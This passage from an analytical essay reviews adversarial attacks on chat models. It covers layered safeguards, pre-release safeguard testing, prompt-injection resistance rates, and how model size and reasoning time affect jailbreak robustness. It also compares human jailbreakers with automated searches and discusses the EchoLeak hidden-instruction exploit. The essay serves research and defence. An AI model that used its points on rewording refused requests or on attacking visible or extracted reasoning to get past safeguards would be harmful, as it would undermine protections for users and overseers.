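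Suppose that each of two layers lets through one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 100 gets past both, and an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average instead of ten. If they fail on the same inputs, the second layer adds nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that defeat both, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors in 2017. But 100 attempts also give the company many more chances to notice the attacker and close the account, so the third layer matters even though it doesn't block an attack as it happens.

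In an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, one layer of safeguards failed while another worked. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants with different safeguards switched on. An early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied a new variant that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

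The episode supports Perez and colleagues' 2022 hope that testing before release would give defenders an advantage. However, the published result covers only refusals on a set of test requests, and someone who keeps trying and adapts to each refusal is a harder test.

Anthropic reported encouraging results at about the same time. Its system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, give no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for either of two models released in September 2026 (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026; *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, 2026). The company chose a wide safety margin in both cases, and it acknowledged that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless requests. This is the same kind of trade-off as in robust image models, which were less accurate than ordinary ones.

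Much of the protection against attacks seems to come from safeguards outside the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. New models also don't always improve on earlier ones in every way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged seeing jailbreak resistance get worse and then adjusting when the two models refuse high-risk requests.

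According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material such as web pages. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt-injection test in its system card, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

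A 97.13% score means that 2.87% of the test attacks worked. If each new attempt had that chance independently, someone who made n attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9713ⁿ

which is 25% for ten attempts and 95% for a hundred. At 99.99%, a hundred attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this, while one whose ideas are all alike may do worse. Still, the difference between the two scores is large in practice, especially for an agent that reads thousands of pages written by strangers.

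Nasr and colleagues bypassed both single filters and combinations of them, and concluded that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem. They still thought filters were worth having, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues also accepted that layered systems had clearly protected users from harmful content. But they objected that outsiders find it hard to test a complex, partly secret system properly, so it may seem safer than it is.

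These positions are compatible. Layered defenses have probably made attacks on the leading commercial models slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown that a determined attacker with enough time would fail. Which of these facts matters more depends on the harm. A company can tolerate an occasional rude reply, but perhaps not even one working recipe for a weapon.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

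In 2021, Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li had seen little improvement in worst-case robustness from larger models and did not know whether further scaling would bring it. Later studies mostly support their doubts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger models without special safety training were more robust on some tasks but not on others. Attackers' success rates, however, rose smoothly as they used more computing power.

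The study also found that when defenders doubled their spending on adversarial training, attackers could keep the same success rate without doubling theirs, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their spending. If the attacker's spending only had to grow with the square root of the defender's, for instance, a defender who spent 100 times as much would make attacks only ten times as expensive.

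Size did help in one way, since the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued beyond the sizes in the study, a large enough model with adversarial training would take more resources to attack than to defend. This fits a hint from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, where larger models were harder to attack only if they had been trained for harmlessness by reinforcement learning.

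*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern in three versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models took more computing power to attack but were not correspondingly better at resisting jailbreaks. The benefit of size also depended on the kind of attack. All three models are tiny by commercial standards, so the result is weak evidence about whether something changes at a much larger scale.

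Scaling up a model's reasoning time was hardly an option when these expectations formed. Since late 2024, many chat models have written out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases, though with important exceptions, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew, without any adversarial training for the tasks.

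OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning can make models more robust is the best evidence against the expectation that scale alone would not help. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. They added that hidden reasoning isn't always safe either, because attackers may be able to extract it and because some models use outside tools while they reason.

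*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that the benefit of extra reasoning varies because reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. An adversarially trained model can recognise more of the attacked input and apply its safety rules to it, so extra reasoning should help most in models that are already robust. The experiments included white-box attacks on images, the setting in which the field began. They showed that less robust models also benefited when the attacker could make only smaller changes, as the hypothesis predicts.

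If this is right, reasoning time multiplies the effect of robust training but can't replace it. The same limit had already appeared in the Go program KataGo, where more computation before each move made the program harder to beat but didn't make it safe.

### Attackers who simply type

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers rarely need to hide their changes, and Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers don't compute gradients. Experience with chat models has supported both claims. Users produced the early jailbreaks of ChatGPT by persuading the model in conversation, without any calculation. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2023 that a user attacking a chatbot doesn't need stealth.

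People also remained better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because hundreds of people tried and only one needed to succeed. Even so, the result is the opposite of what happens with images, where a simple program finds attacks far more effectively than any person. When Zou and colleagues' automated attack failed on GPT-3.5, one of them spent at most 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and nearly all of the requests then worked.

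Gradients are still useful. Gradient attacks broke the models that accept images, produced the attack texts that transferred to commercial chatbots in 2023, and defeated one of the twelve defences 96% of the time. But Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and recommended methods that work directly on the text, including ones in which another language model proposes and revises the attacks. Such methods don't need access to the target's weights. The typical attacker of the future may therefore be automated, though not in the way image researchers expected.

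Evidence about real attackers is thinner than evidence from contests and laboratory tests. Cross describes one known case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let hidden instructions extract private data without the user doing anything. It shows that the weakness existed in a widely used commercial assistant, but not how often criminals exploit such weaknesses or how they find them.

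The sceptics of 2018 wanted researchers to study realistic attackers, and with chat models researchers largely did. Rando and colleagues describe how this made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label, and researchers can agree on how much each pixel may be altered. With chat models, "harmful" has no formal definition, an attacker may write anything, and no known method finds the worst possible input.

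Researchers now often rely on a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. Attackers may be able to fool a judge, and a defence that contains a filter resembling the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

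Rando and colleagues wanted some researchers to return to small, well-defined problems, like the Lp-bounded attacks that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy studied. They also presented the opposing view that the field may look stuck only because it has finally taken on the real problem, and that newer models seem harder to attack. They accepted that typical attacks might have become harder, but thought there had been hardly any improvement in the worst case.

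### The five expectations

| Expectation | Who held it, and when | Outcome | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned systems of every kind can be attacked | Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016; OpenAI, 2017 | Held, for chat models, models that accept images, and superhuman Go programs | Strong that attacks exist; weak on how much effort they take |
| Methods from images carry over | Papernot and colleagues, 2016; Wallace and colleagues, 2019 | Held fully for models that accept images; for text, transfer and adaptive testing carried over better than gradient search | Strong for images, moderate for text |
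| Defences fail against adaptive attackers | Carlini and Wagner, 2017; Athalye and colleagues, 2018; Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Held for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested; layered commercial systems have become harder to break, but nobody has shown them to be secure | Strong for published defences; moderate for layered systems, mostly from the developers' own tests |
| Scale alone does not bring robustness | Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li, 2021, tentatively | Held for model size; longer reasoning often helped, mainly when attackers could not see it | Moderate, because the studies of size used fairly small models |
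| Real attackers do not need small perturbations or gradients | Gilmer and colleagues, 2018; Evtimov and colleagues, 2020; Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022 | Held; people writing ordinary language outperformed automated searches | Strong from contests, thin on actual crime |
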